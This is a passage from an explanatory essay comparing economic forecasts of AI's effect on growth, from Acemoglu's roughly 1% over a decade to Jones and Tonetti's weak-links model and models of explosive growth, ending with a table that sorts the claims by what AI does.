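Here *s* is those tasks' share of GDP, and *σ* (sigma) measures how easily one task can replace another. At *σ* = 0.5, tasks combine as they do in the example of goods and care. A lower *σ* means stronger bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3.

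| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of GDP | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software | 2% | +1% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work, standing for cognitive tasks | 33% | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The paper's most striking result is that a machine that did all cognitive work instantly would add 19% to GDP, about as much as nine years of growth at 2%. The paper prints the figure as 18%.

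The 19% figure holds the output of the other tasks fixed, which in effect assumes that everyone who used to do cognitive work stops working. If those people moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the workers and machines already doing them, the output of those tasks would rise by half and GDP would rise by about 78%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since they would have to learn new jobs and share the existing machines. But 19% is still a poor guide to the long run, when people would have had time to move.

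Charles Jones has published a similar calculation, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and GDP again rises by 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's calculation, says the cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs. With that share, the same formula gives 19% only if *σ* is even lower, about 0.2.

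### How fast the weak links could disappear

These calculations assume a fixed set of tasks that machines can do. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, the set grows. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Workers in this version do move to the tasks that remain.

The paper fits its model to American history since 1950, using ChatGPT's lists of the essential tasks in each industry and its estimates of which ones companies had automated and when. The paper calls this measurement "heroic". It estimates that if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened. It also estimates that machines have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. But if ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The forecasts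 therefore depend on a very uncertain measurement.

They then run the model forward in two ways.

| | AI continues past trends | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---:|---:|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

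Infinite income in the model means only that growth keeps speeding up until the equations break down, since real income can't be infinite. The fast case also starts at about twice the actual growth rate. Jones and Tonetti treat the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

The speed at which human tasks disappear makes most of the difference. At the start, the share of tasks that people do shrinks by 1.7% a year in the slow case and by 4% in the fast one. At those constant rates, the share would halve in about 41 years or 17 years. Jones and Tonetti give a rough test of whether growth will eventually explode even with a constant population:

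feedback strength = [human productivity growth + automation rate ÷ (1 − *σ*)] ÷ output growth

Growth explodes if the result is above 1. In the slow case it is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) ÷ 3, which is just under 1, and in the fast case it is about 2. An automation rate of 1.8% instead of 1.7% would raise the slow case above 1. Yet for the next 75 years, the slow case looks almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep a few. For most decisions people make today, the speed of automation matters much more than whether it is ever complete.

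The estimates may already have changed. Jones and Tonetti warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers are preliminary, and by July Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) was citing growth of 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen sooner than they assume.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) lists three things the model leaves out. The model has only one stock of ideas, which improves every task according to a fixed formula, so researchers can't concentrate on the worst bottleneck. AI in the model also can't improve itself separately from everything else. And the only workers are people, whose numbers grow slowly, although a company might one day add digital workers as easily as it buys servers. All three omissions make growth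 in the model slower. Coey acknowledges that proposing additions is much easier than building a better model.

### Models in which growth accelerates without limit

*Explosive growth from AI automation (2023)*, which Erdil wrote with Tamay Besiroglu, explains why standard growth models behave differently once machines can replace people. As in Binder's calculation, companies can then reinvest their profits in workers as well as machines, and doubling both should roughly double output. A larger economy also does more research, and everyone can use the results. If better technology adds another 10%, each doubling of inputs multiplies output by 2.2, which pays for the next doubling sooner.

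Binder's calculation leaves out this last step, so his economy grows quickly but at a steady rate.

New ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when feedback would overcome this. They include a technological loop, in which progress in one research field makes other fields more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

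Progress speeds up if AI's capacity for research grows faster than the amount of research needed for each new doubling of its abilities. Suppose each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also triples the amount of research AI can do, each takes two-thirds as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. If each doubling raised research capacity by only half, each would take a third longer than the last, and progress would slow down.

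In their own simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's fast case is consistent with that finding, but it takes about 40 years because machines take over the remaining tasks much more slowly.

The evidence doesn't yet show how strong these loops are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper on AI that improves AI, lists measuring the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when economic feedback is included as a task for future research. The limits Erdil and Barnett describe also matter here, since an AI that writes better software will eventually need more chips. The six-year figure is best read as a warning that a small amount of automation outside software could matter a great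 deal, rather than as a predicted date.

Epoch AI's larger model, *GATE* (2025), uses three linked modules to trace how investment leads to more computing power, better algorithms, automation and economic growth. Part of the extra output then pays for more AI, and the cycle repeats. Users can change the assumptions, including how much frictions slow the process. The result depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to automate each task, which nobody knows for most physical work. GATE is therefore more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a growth rate.

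### Acemoglu's forecast and what followed

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel laureate whose estimate Binder criticises. In 2024 he predicted that AI would add roughly 1% to US GDP over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could affect by the share that companies could profitably automate, then by the average saving:

20% × 23% × 14.4% = about 0.66%

That is the total TFP gain over the decade. GDP rises a little more because companies also invest. He thought even the TFP estimate might be too high, because the experiments used to estimate the savings had mostly tested AI on fairly easy tasks.

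The method holds AI near its 2023 abilities, as Binder objects. It also leaves out new products and faster research, so it is of little use for estimating the effects of AI that can run projects or control robots. Jones and Tonetti report a reply from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. That would add up to about 7% over a decade, roughly ten times Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of 0.66%.

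American productivity growth has since been a little faster than before the pandemic. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the difference at about 0.7 percentage points a year for the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. This happens to match Aghion and Bunel's figure, but it includes the effects of everything that raised productivity, not only AI. Productivity growth also often speeds up or slows down for years at a time, so we can't use this figure to determine which forecast is right.

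Growth forecasts still differ by far more than economists usually disagree. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts Acemoglu with the investment firm ARK Invest, which considers growth of 7% a year plausible, and with Epoch AI, which has suggested growth could exceed 20% under certain conditions. At 7% the economy doubles in about ten years, and at 20% in less than four. In a more recent paper, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl write that economists are "far from a consensus".

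Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* (2026) describes a paper that tries to infer the size of the coming boom from how much companies spend on data centres. The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the paper projects $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States. Companies wouldn't plan to spend this much if they expected Acemoglu's result. But they could be wrong, and each might overspend because it fears losing customers to the others.

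### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry that AI could slow science, also expect it to change the economy slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. AI models can improve in months, but companies still have to change jobs, rules and habits, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Companies move especially carefully where mistakes can kill people.

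Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned the whole factory so that each machine could have its own motor, which took about 40 years. Charles Jones similarly says in his slides that electricity and computers took 50 years to change the economy.

AI could shorten this delay by doing some of the work of its own adoption, such as redesigning a factory or training staff, which electric motors couldn't do. New companies built around AI could also take customers from slower ones. But competition works slowly in hospitals, schools and government, and it can't remove a legal requirement that a human make the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest for the next several years and for heavily regulated work. It is weaker for a world with cheap, capable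 robots, where a company could build an automated factory without persuading people at an existing one to change.

### What each claim measures

Most of the large figures in this debate depend on how much of the physical work AI can do or direct. The table sorts them by what AI does. The figures measure different things, so they can't be multiplied together or ranked by size. Only the figure from Adesiji and colleagues summarises measured results.

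| What AI does | Size of the effect | Effect on what | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only advises or does desk work | About 1% in total over ten years | US GDP | Acemoglu | Companies can profitably automate about one task in twenty |
| Only advises or does desk work | 19%, once | US GDP | Jones and Tonetti | AI does half of all paid work perfectly, and nobody moves to other work |
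| Directs people | About 10 times, once | Physical output | Davidson and Hadshar | Gains from better workers, better management and more manual workers multiply |
| Directs people and laboratory equipment | About 10 times or more | Speed of discovery in biology | Amodei | AI finds powerful new tools ten times as often, and other advances follow |
| Runs automated laboratories | 6 times fewer, at the median | Experiments needed to reach a target | Adesiji and colleagues | The comparison is usually with random choice |
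| Runs automated laboratories | 10 times | Data per dollar | Kelly, of Ginkgo | Staff, space and equipment make up most of the cost |
| Runs self-expanding industry | Doubling in about a year | Robots and factories | Davidson and Hadshar | AI labour is unlimited and factories run day and night |
| Runs self-expanding industry | Doubling in 15 to 26 months | Physical output | Binder | Machines do all the work, and industries are already in the right proportions |
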